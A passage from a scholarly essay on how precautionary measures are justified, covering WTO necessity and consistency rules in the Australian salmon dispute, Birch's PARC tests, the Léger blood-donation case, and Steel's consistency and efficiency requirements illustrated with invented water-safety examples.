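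### The alternative measure in trade law

The WTO's SPS Agreement states the necessity requirement more exactly. Article 5.6 forbids food safety and plant or animal health measures that restrict trade more than required to achieve the importing state's chosen level of protection. Under its footnote, a measure breaks this rule only if there is another measure that:

1. is reasonably available, taking technical and economic feasibility into account;
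2. achieves the state's chosen level of protection; and
3. is significantly less restrictive to trade.

A single alternative has to meet all three conditions. Because it must be "reasonably available" and "significantly" less restrictive, the importing state need not build an inspection service it cannot afford or change its rules for a trivial gain to traders.

The second condition can help the exporter, because the alternative only has to reach the chosen level of protection. In the flower example, the island accepts one outbreak every 1,000 years, and quarantine would reduce the rate to one every 2,000. Suppose a fungicide dip would reduce it to one every 1,200 years and keep the flowers fresh. The dip is less effective than quarantine but still meets the island's level, so quarantine breaches Article 5.6. A judge who required the alternative to be as effective as quarantine would uphold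 the quarantine. The distinction matters for precaution because the strictest measure often removes more risk than the authority intended.

The complaining state must make the case for a less restrictive alternative. In a dispute over Japan's testing rules for imported fruit, a panel accepted an alternative derived from its experts' advice. The Appellate Body reversed this finding in 1999 because the United States, the complainant, had not argued for that alternative. In the salmon dispute, the gap in Australia's own risk report helped Australia on this point. Doubt should not count against the complainant in such a case, because the authority could have reduced it and did not.

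### Birch's four tests

Courts mostly leave it to legislators to decide how much risk is acceptable. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, considers cases where people disagree about whether a being or system can feel anything, such as insects, unresponsive patients and AI systems. He proposes to judge precautions by four "PARC tests", which he develops in the book itself. He does not offer them as a definition of proportionality. They are questions for a panel of ordinary citizens to discuss, in this order:

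1. Permissibility in principle: could the measure be acceptable at all, given the law and shared values? A measure that involves torture fails at once. A lockdown passes to the next test, because the law allows governments to restrict freedom of movement in some circumstances.
2. Adequacy: does the measure reduce the risk to an acceptable level? If no permissible measure can do that, does this one reduce the risk as much as any of them?
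3. Reasonable necessity: does the measure avoid harms and costs beyond those reasonably needed for adequacy?
4. Consistency: does the measure fit with the way society treats other risks, including any new risks the measure creates? A panel may break with past practice if it can justify doing so.

Before the panel meets, policymakers and their scientific advisers publish a shortlist of feasible options, and outside groups can add others. The panel of about 150 randomly selected people then hears from experts and may bring in members of affected groups. It debates and votes on each test in turn, setting aside any option that fails.

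The experts estimate what each option would do and how confident they are, and the citizens decide what risk is acceptable and whether the burdens are justified. Birch gives citizens this role because he thinks experts have no special authority over conflicts of values. He would normally want elected politicians to follow the panel. If the panel contradicted a government's core policy, for instance by recommending a moratorium on AI to a government elected to invest in it, he would consider a referendum.

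Suppose a panel had to assess a ban on octopus farming. Some evidence suggests that octopuses can feel pain. In experiments, they tended the site of an injury and avoided a chamber where they had felt its effects, but came to prefer one where they had felt the effects of a local anaesthetic. A ban would restrict trade, but that would hardly make it impermissible in principle. To judge adequacy, experts would compare the likely suffering under a ban with that under a welfare code on tank space and slaughter, and the citizens would decide how much risk of suffering they could accept. If the code was adequate, the ban would probably fail the test of reasonable necessity. If no code was adequate, the panel could go on to test the ban for consistency, asking why it should ban octopus farms but not pig farms, and whether fishermen would catch more wild octopuses instead.

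Adequacy is a stricter test than suitability. Spot checks on the island's flowers would be suitable because they would halve the expected outbreaks, but inadequate because they would not reach the island's chosen level of protection. Reasonable necessity resembles Article 5.6, since both compare the alternative with an acceptable level of risk rather than with the full effect of the strictest measure.

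Birch has no separate balancing test, which can cause trouble when no option reaches an acceptable level of risk. For example, one permissible measure might cut a risk by 60 per cent at modest cost, and another might cut it by 62 per cent at enormous cost. Only the second is adequate, because it delivers the greatest available reduction. It cannot then be rejected under the reasonable necessity test, because adequacy cannot be achieved for less. Under a balancing test, a panel would consider whether the extra two percentage points were worth the extra cost. A sensible panel might avoid the result by reading "reasonably" generously or by ruling out the expensive measure at the start, but either way it would be balancing without a test that requires it.

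Uncertainty makes this more serious because, when the size of a threat is unknown, a ban is often the only option a panel can expect to remove the most risk, so the second half of the adequacy test will tend to favour it. The tests also contain no rule about who must prove that a milder measure would work. Experts report their confidence, and a vote decides what remains unresolved. This is more open than a court's deference to legislators, but two panels with the same evidence could give the benefit of the doubt to opposite sides.

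The shortlist raises another problem for necessity, because a panel can find the least restrictive measure only among the options it considers. Birch observes that experts selected the options for Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly, and seem to have left out some radical proposals. He proposes letting outside groups force feasible options onto the list. A manufacturer could use this right to put its milder measure before the panel, which is close to what trade law requires of a complainant.

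The journal *Animal Sentience* followed the précis with 21 commentaries, most of them on the science and philosophy of sentience. Those that bear on proportionality include Farhan Lakhany's *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), on a dilemma between neutrality and guidance, and Tomasz Żuradzki's *The varieties of precaution* (2026), on which risks and whose attitudes to risk should count. Żuradzki's topic matters especially for the adequacy test because a panel may contain both cautious people and people who readily take risks, and a majority vote on the acceptable level will impose one group's attitude on the other. Birch accepts this as a consequence of settling conflicts of values democratically. If a properly informed panel decided that there should be no limit on what people may do to octopuses, he would accept that verdict for public policy, though not for his own life.

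## Non-discrimination and consistency with comparable measures

A measure can be no stricter than its aim requires and still be unfair if it burdens some people and spares others who pose the same danger. The European Commission set two conditions to prevent this: non-discrimination and consistency with comparable measures.

Non-discrimination compares the people or products that a single measure affects, while consistency with comparable measures compares the measure with earlier ones in areas where the data are complete. (Steel's consistency requirement is a different test.) Suppose a country bans a suspect food dye, but only in imported sweets. Domestic sweets with the same dye are just as risky, so the ban discriminates. Extending the ban to all sweets removes the discrimination, but the ban may still be inconsistent with comparable measures if the country only capped the dose of a similar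 dye that toxicologists had studied fully. The two conditions overlap in practice, because a government can put its strict and lax rules for similar dyes into one law or two, and a producer under the strict rule has the same complaint either way.

The European Commission says authorities should not arbitrarily treat people or products differently on the basis of geographical origin or production process. Authorities may still take these into account, because they are sometimes relevant to the risk. *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023) gives the example of the "travel bubble" that the Baltic states formed in May 2020. Residents of the three countries could move freely between them, but arrivals from other European countries had to isolate for 14 days. Where someone lives can be a rough sign of exposure to Covid-19, though nationality does not cause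 the disease. Requiring arrivals from a country to isolate was reasonable if infection was more common there than in the Baltic states, and arbitrary if it was not.

### What makes two situations comparable

Both conditions depend on which situations count as comparable, and the Commission does not define this. One could compare products, hazards, exposure or the strength of the evidence.

Product type is the easiest basis for comparison to check at a border, but it is a poor guide to risk. Different products can carry the same disease, and the same herring poses different risks when eaten and when used as bait. The hazard, meaning the kind of harm that might occur, is a better guide, but exposure also matters. If two factories use the same toxic solvent, one in sealed tanks and the other in open vats, their workers' exposure differs so much that identical rules would make little sense.

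A regulator may have good reason to treat two pesticides differently if a dozen studies link one to nerve damage and only one study links the other to it. However, regulators do not need equally strong evidence on two hazards to compare them. The Commission tells authorities to compare a poorly understood risk with areas where all the data are available, which would be impossible if the evidence had to match.

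It seems best to decide whether two situations are comparable before asking whether treating them differently is justified. If they share a hazard, the authority should explain the different treatment, and differences in exposure or evidence may provide that explanation. Authorities often cannot observe exposure directly, so they use a proxy such as nationality or, in some AI laws, the amount of training compute, which inevitably misclassifies some people.

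### Salmon, bait and aquarium fish

Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon to keep out fish diseases. At the same time it admitted other uncooked fish for eating, whole frozen herring for use as bait, and live ornamental fish, often without any controls. Canada challenged the ban under the SPS Agreement. According to the report of the WTO's Appellate Body, a state breaches Article 5.5 of that agreement if three things are true:

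1. It has adopted different levels of protection in different but comparable situations.
2. The differences are arbitrary or unjustifiable.
3. They result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade.

On the first element, Australia argued that situations are comparable only if they involve both the same diseases and the same biological and economic consequences. The Appellate Body held that either is enough, and that one shared disease is sufficient. The products need not be alike. The panel had assumed that the difference between a ban and free entry reflected a difference in levels of protection, and Australia did not appeal that point.

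The situations were easily shown to be comparable, so most of the argument concerned whether the difference in treatment was justified. The panel had found that bait herring and ornamental fish could be presumed to pose at least as high a risk as salmon. This is plausible, since anglers put bait straight into the water, while most salmon goes to a kitchen. Australia replied that the panel had considered only diseases already detected in salmon, and so had denied Australia the right to be cautious.

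The Appellate Body rejected this argument on the facts, because the panel had also considered diseases detected in the other fish but not yet in salmon. It added that if the panel counted every undetected disease for salmon, it would have to do the same for bait and ornamental fish. The comparison would then become highly speculative and would probably produce the same result. A state may therefore act on a suspected risk, but it may not consider such risks only for the product that competes with its own industry.

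For the third element, the panel had relied on several warning signs taken together. The distinctions were arbitrary, the gap between a ban and free entry was large, and Australia had no proper risk assessment for the ban. A 1995 draft report had recommended admitting ocean-caught Pacific salmon under certain conditions, but the 1996 final report recommended keeping the ban without explaining the change. The panel thought that pressure from the domestic salmon industry might have prompted the change. It also doubted whether Australia controlled the movement of salmon within its own borders as strictly as imports, but the Appellate Body gave this point little weight.

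The Appellate Body removed one item from the panel's list, Australia's discrimination between salmon and other fish, because it only repeated the point about arbitrary distinctions. It still upheld the finding that Australia had breached Article 5.5. The evidence of protectionism was circumstantial, but authorities seldom record such a motive, and the unexplained reversal is hard to reconcile with a purely scientific decision.

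Article 5.5 is narrower than the Commission's two conditions. A state that treats similar risks differently through confusion breaches the article only if the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

Canada won the case, but the ruling did not oblige Australia to treat salmon as leniently as bait. According to *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon*, by the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), the government lifted the ban in July 1999 and tightened quarantine for several other species. Canada challenged the new rules too. In February 2000 a panel found ten of the eleven measures consistent with the SPS Agreement but objected to a requirement that imported salmon be "consumer-ready" before release from quarantine. It also faulted a separate Tasmanian measure that kept some Canadian salmon out of most of the state. A government can thus remove an inconsistency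 by making the lax rule stricter, in which case the complaining exporter may gain less than it hoped.

### Who may give blood

On 29 April 2009 a doctor at a blood collection centre in Metz turned away Geoffrey Léger because he had had sex with another man. A French decree issued that January permanently excluded all such men from donating. Léger sued, and a court in Strasbourg asked the EU's highest court whether the exclusion was compatible with EU rules on blood safety.

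The hazard and its frequency in the population were well known. According to French data cited in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Geoffrey Léger v Ministre des Affaires sociales* (2015), men who have sex with men accounted for 48 per cent of new HIV infections between 2003 and 2008. About 1 per cent of them became infected each year, a rate 200 times that of the heterosexual population. The exclusion was precautionary only in the sense that nobody could be certain whether an individual donor was infected, because tests miss HIV during a "window period" just after infection.

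EU rules permanently excluded people whose sexual behaviour put them at high risk, and temporarily excluded those whose behaviour put them at lower risk. The French text used the same word, "risk", for both. The judges read the rules as requiring a greater risk for permanent exclusion because it is the stricter measure. They matched the measure to the size of the risk, as Steel and Trouwborst would.

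The judges then found that the decree might discriminate on grounds of sexual orientation, because it treated gay men less favourably than heterosexual men. The infection figures, if reliable and still relevant, could provide an objective ground for some difference in treatment. They were not enough to justify permanent exclusion of the whole group. The Court of Justice told the Strasbourg court to look for less onerous methods that would still give patients a high level of protection:

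- Better testing, or quarantine of donated blood until the window period has passed, provided that the burden is not excessive.
- A questionnaire and interview about the donor's own behaviour, such as how recently he had sex, whether he used protection and whether his relationship is stable.

If either would work, permanent exclusion would be disproportionate. The Court left that finding to Strasbourg.

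The short window period is a fairly strong argument for a milder rule. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-528/13* (2014), Paolo Mengozzi put this period at 12 days for HIV-1 and 22 days for HIV-2. Blood keeps for up to 45 days, so clinics could store a donation for 22 days before testing it. A donor who last had sex two months ago is outside the window, so excluding him for life would add almost no protection, except against testing errors and untruthful answers.

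Mengozzi also compared the exclusion with France's other rules for donors. Someone whose partner was HIV-positive had to wait only four months, and a woman whose partner had had sex with men faced no specific bar. A man who had once had protected sex with another man was excluded for life, whereas a heterosexual who regularly had unprotected sex was excluded only temporarily. These comparisons weaken the case for the exclusion because the hazard is the same virus and exposure may be greater in the cases treated more leniently. The judges did not address them, although they would have supported the same conclusion without relying on any new technology.

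The Court was more demanding in *Léger* than in *Afton*, where doubt about milder limits on a fuel additive counted against the manufacturer. It would accept the exclusion in *Léger* only if it was established that the risk was high and that no less onerous method would work. The difference is understandable, since the exclusion affected people's right not to be discriminated against. But it means that the standard of justification for a precautionary measure depends on whom the measure burdens as well as on the state of the science.

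### Discrimination as a catastrophe

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne argue that precaution against people raises objections that precaution against chemicals does not. It may be wrong to single out some groups at all. A trait that is correlated with a danger may not cause it, and even if it does, people may not be responsible for having the trait. A weak correlation also may not be enough to justify restricting someone who has rights.

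They model the resulting conflict with lexical utilities, adapting earlier work by Bartha, DesRoches and Steel. Each outcome gets a list of numbers in order of priority, rather than a single number. A decision-maker compares options by the expected value of the first number and turns to the second only to break a tie. If the first number represents catastrophes, no amount of ordinary benefit can make up for a higher risk of catastrophe.

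Suppose the choice is between accepting and excluding men who have sex with men as donors. Let *p* be the probability that an undetected infection reaches a patient if they may donate, and score that catastrophe as −1. Accepting them then has a first value of −*p*, and excluding them has one of 0. If infection is the only catastrophe, exclusion ranks higher whenever *p* is above zero.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne then allow discrimination to count as a catastrophe too. Unlike infection, it is certain to happen if the men are excluded. Three imaginary people rank the two catastrophes differently:

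| Person | Ranking | First value if accepted | First value if excluded | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Infection is worse than any discrimination | −*p* | 0 | Exclude |
| Bob | Discrimination is worse than any infection | 0 | −1 | Accept |
| Carmen | The two can be traded off, with discrimination scored −α | −*p* | −α | Accept if *p* is less than α |

The paper does not claim that any of the three is right. It accepts that the model has many free values, but argues that the model determines a decision once someone has supplied them. According to the paper, the model also directs attention to better questions: whether the two catastrophes are commensurable and which one to avoid first. On this view, a dispute between precaution and non-discrimination is a dispute between two kinds of harm, and opponents of exclusion may be reasoning in the same way as its supporters.

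If donors resembled the group as a whole, an infection rate of 1 per cent a year and a window of 12 days would put about one man in 3,000 from the excluded group in the window at any moment. For heterosexuals, the figure would be about one in 600,000. Because that is still above zero, Anna's ranking would exclude them too and end blood donation. She can avoid this by counting deaths from a blood shortage as an equal catastrophe, but then she has to weigh probabilities, as Carmen does.

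Carmen also has to decide what *p* refers to. It is tiny for one donor but close to 1 for 100,000 donors, of whom about 33 would be in the window. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne recognise that she needs the number of extra infections before she can weigh them against discrimination. The model also contains only two options and omits the Court's main concern, screening each donor by behaviour. Carmen could easily include this third option and might well prefer it, but Anna could not accept it while any risk remained.

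### Past measures as a benchmark

The blood rules and the salmon ban both show the value of comparing a measure with others. An official can nearly always make a single uncertain risk sound frightening, but has a harder time explaining why a similar or larger risk is treated less strictly. A critic can ask for that explanation without knowing how large either risk is.

The Commission's requirement goes further, however, because authorities must model a precautionary measure on measures taken where all the data are available. Full data do not guarantee a good rule. Suppose an old solvent is known to damage nerves, but factories may use it if workers wear gloves because the industry blocked stricter rules decades ago. If a new solvent might cause the same damage, consistency with comparable measures suggests requiring gloves again, and the old compromise would then set the standard for every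 later solvent.

The authority can instead tighten the old rule, as Australia did with its other fish, if it controls both rules and has the political strength to change them. A regulator responsible only for new chemicals may lack both that control and that strength. It could then depart from the old rule because that rule is too lax, provided that it says so openly, as Birch's consistency test would allow.

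An authority without full data may also be unable to copy the old measure. For example, it may have set a dose limit on an old dye when nobody knows what dose of the new one is harmful. The requirement is more workable if "comparable" means aiming at a similar level of protection, even by different means. A temporary ban on the new dye could then be consistent with a dose limit on the old one.

Consistency is harder to achieve when a hazard has no precedent, because officials cannot identify an "equivalent area" without knowing what the hazard resembles, and that may itself be disputed. For example, genetically modified crops were likened to both conventional breeding and invasive species, and each analogy provided a different set of past measures to copy.

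Under the Appellate Body's approach, similar consequences can make two situations comparable even if the diseases differ. A government could similarly compare a new technology that might kill thousands of people with dams or chemical plants that might do the same, whatever the mechanism. The comparison would help it judge whether its level of protection was consistent with the level it applies to those hazards, but not how likely the new disaster was or which safeguards would prevent it.

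If even that comparison fails, the authority can rely on the Commission's qualification that its conditions apply "wherever possible". Non-discrimination still applies, because the people affected by a first measure can be compared with one another. The authority should also record its reasons carefully, since its first measure is likely to become the benchmark for the next one.

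## Steel's requirement that a precaution pass its own test

Steel's consistency requirement applies to every precaution. The version of the precautionary principle that justifies the precaution must not also recommend against it. An authority can check this even when the hazard has no precedent.

An authority can apply the requirement in four steps:

1. Fix a harm condition: how grave must the harm be?
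2. Fix a knowledge condition: how strong must the evidence of that harm be?
3. Check that the threat meets both conditions.
4. Check that the effects of the precaution do not meet both.

If the threat fails at step 3, this version of the precautionary principle gives no reason to act. If the precaution fails at step 4, the version recommends both taking it and not taking it. The authority can then try a milder precaution or different conditions, but it must apply the same conditions to the threat and the precaution.

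### A carbon tax and a war

According to Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, one version of the precautionary principle that Steel favours recommends phasing out or significantly restricting an activity when there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it can lead to a catastrophe.

Greenhouse gas emissions meet both conditions. Scientists know how the gases warm the planet, and Steel calls the possible effects catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. As a precaution, he considers a gradual carbon tax, with an estimated cost of 1 to 3.5 per cent of world GDP by 2050. In an economy that grows by 2.5 per cent a year, even the higher figure is less than a year and a half of growth. Steel sees little basis for calling this an economic catastrophe, so the tax passes the test.

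A ban on all fossil fuels from next month would probably fail Steel's requirement. Farms, lorries and hospitals depend on these fuels, so millions of people could plausibly go hungry. The requirement can therefore exclude a drastic measure and still allow a milder one against the same threat.

The result also depends on what counts as an effect of the precaution. One per cent of world GDP is roughly a trillion dollars a year, which could pay for a great many vaccines. If failing to buy them counts as a harm of the tax, then the tax has a plausible mechanism for causing mass death. *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) finds a potentially devastating implication in a proposal to count such forgone opportunities as harms. The concern seems justified, because almost any expensive precaution would fail under that proposal. It is better to count only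 the harms that a precaution causes and to assess its ordinary cost under Steel's efficiency requirement. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because the cost can itself kill people if it leads to a deep enough recession.

Steel's other example, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, only illustrates what the principle may be unable to justify. Supporters of the war argued that Iraq might use weapons of mass destruction or pass them to terrorists. Suppose the harm condition is the death of many thousands of people. If a mere possibility is enough evidence, both the weapons and the war meet the condition. As the required evidence gets stronger, the weapons stop meeting the condition before the war does, because it was easier to show that an invasion and its aftermath might kill thousands than that Iraq would mount such an attack.

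A supporter of the invasion could choose a graver harm, such as the nuclear destruction of a city, and say that the war carried no comparable risk. An opponent could reply that weapons might go missing in the chaos of a war and reach the same terrorists. Applying the requirement would not settle their disagreement, because they would still have to compare the evidence for two long chains of events.

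Boyer adds that Steel's historical argument for precaution concerns health and environmental policy, so extending the principle to war needs a separate justification. If the principle does not extend to war, supporters of the invasion cannot use it to justify invading.

### Better evidence for the threat than for the remedy

Both examples depend on whether the evidence is stronger for the threat or for the harm done by the remedy. This is true in general. Suppose a town suspects that its reservoir contains a parasite that could kill dozens of people. It could add a disinfectant, but the by-products might cause enough cancers to kill dozens too. Evidence comes in four levels:

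- Level 1: nobody can rule the harm out.
- Level 2: there is a plausible mechanism.
- Level 3: a few studies point to the harm.
- Level 4: many independent studies agree.

The evidence that the parasite could kill dozens is at level 3, and the evidence that the disinfectant could do so is at level 2.

| Evidence required | Does the parasite meet it? | Does the disinfectant meet it? | Recommendation |
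|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Yes | Yes | For and against the disinfectant |
| Level 2 | Yes | Yes | For and against the disinfectant |
| Level 3 | Yes | No | Use the disinfectant |
| Level 4 | No | No | None |

Only a version that requires level 3 evidence works. If new studies raised the evidence against the disinfectant to level 3, no version would work, because a stricter evidence requirement would apply to both the threat and the remedy.

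For a given grade of harm, let *T* be the strength of the evidence that the threat leads to harm at least that grave, *R* the strength of the evidence that the remedy does, and *k* the strength that the version requires. The version recommends the remedy only if *T* is at least *k*, and avoids recommending against it only if *R* is below *k*. A version can therefore pass only if *R* < *k* ≤ *T*. This is possible only if *R* < *T*, meaning that the evidence that the threat leads to such harm is stronger than the evidence that the remedy does. The town can apply this test without probabilities, but it must be able to rank the two bodies of evidence on one scale.

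The choice of grade can reverse the result, because a small difference in evidence can decide it and all harms above the chosen grade count the same. Suppose many studies show that the disinfectant gives some residents a lasting skin disease. That is level 4 evidence of lasting illness, while the evidence that the parasite causes lasting illness or worse is still level 3. A version that requires level 4 evidence of lasting illness recommends against the disinfectant. Its own precaution, leaving the water untreated, passes because the evidence about the parasite is too weak to count. The version in the table recommends the disinfectant, so the two versions contradict each other even though each passes its own test.

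In *Deciding in the Dark*, an article on regulating synthetic biology, Holm (2019) considers Steel's account a strong reply to the charge of incoherence but worries that incoherence may arise again within it, for example if two consistent versions conflict.

### Fixed thresholds, context and duties

This result helps explain why Steel rejects other answers to the charge of incoherence. One such answer, a minimum-probability threshold, sets *k* once for every case. A threshold at level 2 leads to contradictory recommendations for the town about the disinfectant, and a threshold at level 4 leads to no recommendation. Under Steel's requirement, *k* depends on the remedy being considered.

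Even if the precautionary principle is limited to catastrophes, it can still forbid both action and inaction, as Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) show in *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*. Climate change may be catastrophic, but sharp cuts in emissions might impoverish countries, destabilise governments and make nuclear war more likely. If both dangers are plausible, the principle forbids both making the cuts and not making them. Steel's requirement allows the cuts if the evidence for a climate catastrophe is stronger than the evidence that cuts would lead to war.

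Sandin appeals to context to keep resistant bacteria out of a decision about antibiotics before surgery, which amounts to skipping step 4. Steel considers a more charitable reading, on which the contradiction comes from looking at the decision on two scales. One patient's antibiotics add almost nothing to resistance, but the same prescription for every surgical patient may add a great deal. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) describes a similar problem in which a regulator should allow each of several chemicals but not all of them together, even though they do not interact. Many other decision rules have this problem, so it would not be an objection to precaution in particular.

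Steel replies that critics find a contradiction even on a single scale, for example when a hospital sets a policy for all its patients. Under his requirement, the hospital must consider antibiotic resistance as well as infection. Prescribing antibiotics routinely might fail the requirement, because there is good evidence that both infection and resistance can kill. Prescribing them only before operations with a high risk of infection might pass, because there would be less reason to expect serious resistance.

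Others rely on negative duties, or duties not to do harm, which can also count against the regulator. Koplin and colleagues add that philosophers disagree about whether these duties weigh more than duties to do good, and that those who think they do must still say how much extra weight to give to avoiding harm. Steel's requirement needs no such weight because it treats harm from a regulation and harm from the regulated activity alike.

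### Which version to adopt

Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, objects that the requirement filters actions but does not tell us which version of the precautionary principle to adopt. A version that bans everything cannot justify any precaution, but Munthe argues that this shows only that the version has no practical use, like a rule against needlessly torturing unicorns, not that it is mistaken. He therefore rejects Steel's claim that the requirement eliminates such versions. He instead requires that an acceptable version not systematically ban every option.

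In practice this disagreement matters little, because an official whose rule bans everything will need another rule anyway. Steel's meta-precautionary principle gives him a separate reason to reject many of these versions, since it requires officials to avoid any version that lets scientific uncertainty paralyse them.

Munthe's other, more serious point is that countless versions of the precautionary principle can justify precautions that pass the test, and these versions differ greatly in how much they require people to give up for safety. One may require large sacrifices on weak evidence, while another requires modest ones on good evidence. Munthe thinks only ethics can settle which to adopt.

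Steel offers a way to choose, which Rechnitzer (2022) describes in *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?*. An authority first chooses a safety target and defines harm as a failure to meet it. It then chooses the least demanding knowledge condition that gives a consistent version of the principle. If the town's target is to avoid dozens of deaths, requiring level 1 or 2 gives contradictory advice, so the town must require level 3. The requirement therefore helps determine how much evidence to ask for, as well as which actions to rule out.

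The same procedure partly answers the suspicion that officials will pick a version to suit the result they want. Once they have chosen a target, they cannot set the evidence bar wherever they like, but they can still choose the target. A mayor who dislikes the disinfectant can aim to prevent lasting illness instead of dozens of deaths, and the recommendation reverses. This is the same circularity problem that arises with the chosen level of protection. Requiring the town to state its target before it considers remedies, and to use the same target for other risks, helps.

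According to Rechnitzer, the philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols sees it as a "major weakness" that Steel leaves the value judgements in the harm condition to public deliberation. Rechnitzer thinks Steel would answer that such judgements lie outside the principle, just as cost-benefit analysis does not define a benefit. This is a fair defence of a decision procedure, but it means conceding Munthe's point for the harm condition, because the requirement does not specify how grave a harm must be before a society takes precautions.

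### Vague harms and uneven evidence

Step 4 works only if the same harm condition can apply to both the threat and the remedy. The philosopher Neil Manson doubts that "catastrophe" is clear enough for this. Steel calls climate change catastrophic because of the number of people who could suffer, but judges the carbon tax by its share of world GDP. Manson asks what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic catastrophe, and how to compare the two. He also finds "irreversible" unclear, because Steel seems to use it for damage that takes a long time to repair, and Manson asks how long is too long.

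Steel could reply by comparing the number of people the tax would leave hungry, ill or destitute with the number whom climate change might harm as badly. The GDP figure does not show the first number, because a loss of 1 per cent of world output would be tolerable if everyone shared it but a calamity if it fell only on the poorest countries. The tax would probably still pass, since governments can return the revenue to people on low incomes, but Manson is right that the average cost alone does not show this.

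Manson also suspects that Steel's approach counts the harms of a technology two or three times. Steel applies precaution to how scientists assess evidence, to the rules governments give regulators and to the regulators' own decisions. In Manson's example of genetically modified crops, precautionary scientists are more likely to report that a crop is harmful, and regulators then apply a precautionary rule to that report.

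When applying the consistency requirement, scientists might relax their standards of evidence for the crop's harms but not for the harms of banning it. *T* would then be higher than *R* only because the standards differed. Using the same standard for both kinds of harm would prevent this.

Evidence can also be uneven because researchers have studied one side more than the other. Toxicologists may study a chemical for twenty years while nobody studies its replacement, which then passes step 4 easily. Research on the side effects of regulation would help, but Steel distrusts one kind, risk trade-off analysis, because its advocates concentrate on the bad side effects. Manson replies that this is a complaint about the advocates, not the method. He seems to be right, and Steel's own test needs this kind of research, since a precaution can pass step 4 just because nobody has looked for its harms.

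### Catastrophe on both sides

If the evidence of catastrophe is equally strong for the threat and the remedy, *R* equals *T* and no version of the principle limited to catastrophes can consistently recommend the remedy. Such a version can't consistently recommend avoiding the remedy either, because that would leave the threat in place. The principle is still coherent, but it gives officials no guidance when they may need it most.

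The lexical-utility model of Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, a version of which appeared in the blood donation example, can still yield an answer. It selects the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and uses ordinary benefits and costs only to break ties. If inaction carries a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe and a remedy 1 per cent, a government following the model should choose the remedy whatever its ordinary cost. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) extends the model to dividing resources among several possible catastrophes.

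Stefánsson argues that any such model faces a trilemma: tiny differences have extreme consequences, choices form a cycle, or no choice is permissible. He illustrates the first problem with a government deciding whether to lock down against a respiratory virus, where 10,000 patients in intensive care would count as a catastrophe. The experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 9,999, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then another expert, the least reliable of them all, says 10,000. If the government gives him any credence, no economic gain can justify staying open. It is hard to believe that one more patient could make such a difference to the decision.

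The government could make the threshold vague and say that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. But suppose it compares a series of policies, each of which adds one patient and enough economic gain to make up for it. It should then prefer the second policy to the first, the third to the second, and so on. Eventually it reaches a clearly catastrophic policy, and it should prefer the first policy to that one.

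Another option is to hold that near the threshold there is no definite answer about which policy to prefer. If both policies are then permissible, the circle can return. If neither is, the government is paralysed, as Sunstein said it would be under the precautionary principle.

Human extinction has no such vague boundary, but Stefánsson finds the same problem in its probability. In 2008 some critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator run by the research organisation CERN, would create a black hole that could end humanity. CERN and the courts dismissed the fear, and Stefánsson thinks they were right but could not be absolutely certain. The lexical rule would have forbidden the experiment for even the smallest increase in the chance of extinction, whatever the benefits. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold does not solve the problem, because a slight rise above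 the threshold would still forbid the experiment. A vague threshold leads back to circular choices or paralysis.

Stefánsson accepts that when information is poor, the model may still work better in practice than trying to calculate exact probabilities and utilities. His first problem also seems to affect Steel's original requirement, because one more patient can make a threat meet the harm condition and change the recommendation. Steel can make the change less abrupt by using several versions, with small precautions for moderate harms and stronger ones for graver harms. One more patient might then mean closing concert halls a week earlier instead of locking down the whole country.

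## Steel's efficiency requirement without reliable probabilities

Under Steel's efficiency requirement, an authority should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency requirement for a given threat. A cheap remedy does not pass if equally good evidence suggests that it may do harm as serious as the threat itself, so its low cost does not count in its favor.

Steel says that, under the meta-precautionary principle, authorities should not make the comparison in a way that makes scientific uncertainty grounds for "continual delay". For example, an agency with two workable water filters should not leave the water untreated for ten years while it finds out which is cheaper. It may study the question if it installs one of them in the meantime.

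Steel's efficiency requirement only compares one precaution with another. It is closer to cost-effectiveness, which means reaching a given aim at the lowest cost without putting a price on the aim. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, compares a measure's gains with its losses and may conclude that no measure is worth taking. Steel objects to making precaution depend on such a calculation.

The Rio Declaration also refers to "cost-effective measures", but the phrase there limits which measures the rule covers. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, contrasts Rio with risk researcher Terje Aven's wording, which requires people to take precautions or give up the activity and doesn't mention cost-effectiveness. Under Steel's principle, which falls between the two, cost affects only which precaution to take, unless it is high enough to do comparable harm.

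### Three ways to protect a city's water

Suppose a solvent may be seeping into a city's wells, and nobody knows how toxic it is. Three measures pass the consistency requirement. The example and its figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost (€ million) | People who may still fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| A: dig new wells | 10 | 0 to 5 |
| B: install filters | 4 | 0 to 5 |
| C: warn the public | 2 | 0 to 40 |

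If A and B leave the same number of people ill whatever the solvent turns out to do, the city should prefer B, which saves €6 million, even if it doesn't know the probabilities. Decision theorists say that B dominates A, meaning that B is at least as good in every possible situation and better in at least one. Courts can exclude A at the legal necessity step for a similar reason, though they also consider burdens other than money, such as lost trade or freedom.

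New wells and filters could both leave between 0 and 5 people ill, but each would do better in some situations. The wells might fail if the solvent had reached deep groundwater, and the filters might fail if the solvent broke down into something they could not catch. Equal ranges would therefore not be enough to compare the two measures, and the city would also have to judge which situation was more likely.

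Dominance cannot settle the choice between B and C. If the solvent is harmless, the warning works as well as the filters at half the price. If it is very toxic, the warning leaves 35 more people ill. The city can decide by setting a limit on the number of illnesses it will accept. A limit of 10 rules out C, which might leave 40 people ill, and B is the cheaper of the two remaining options.

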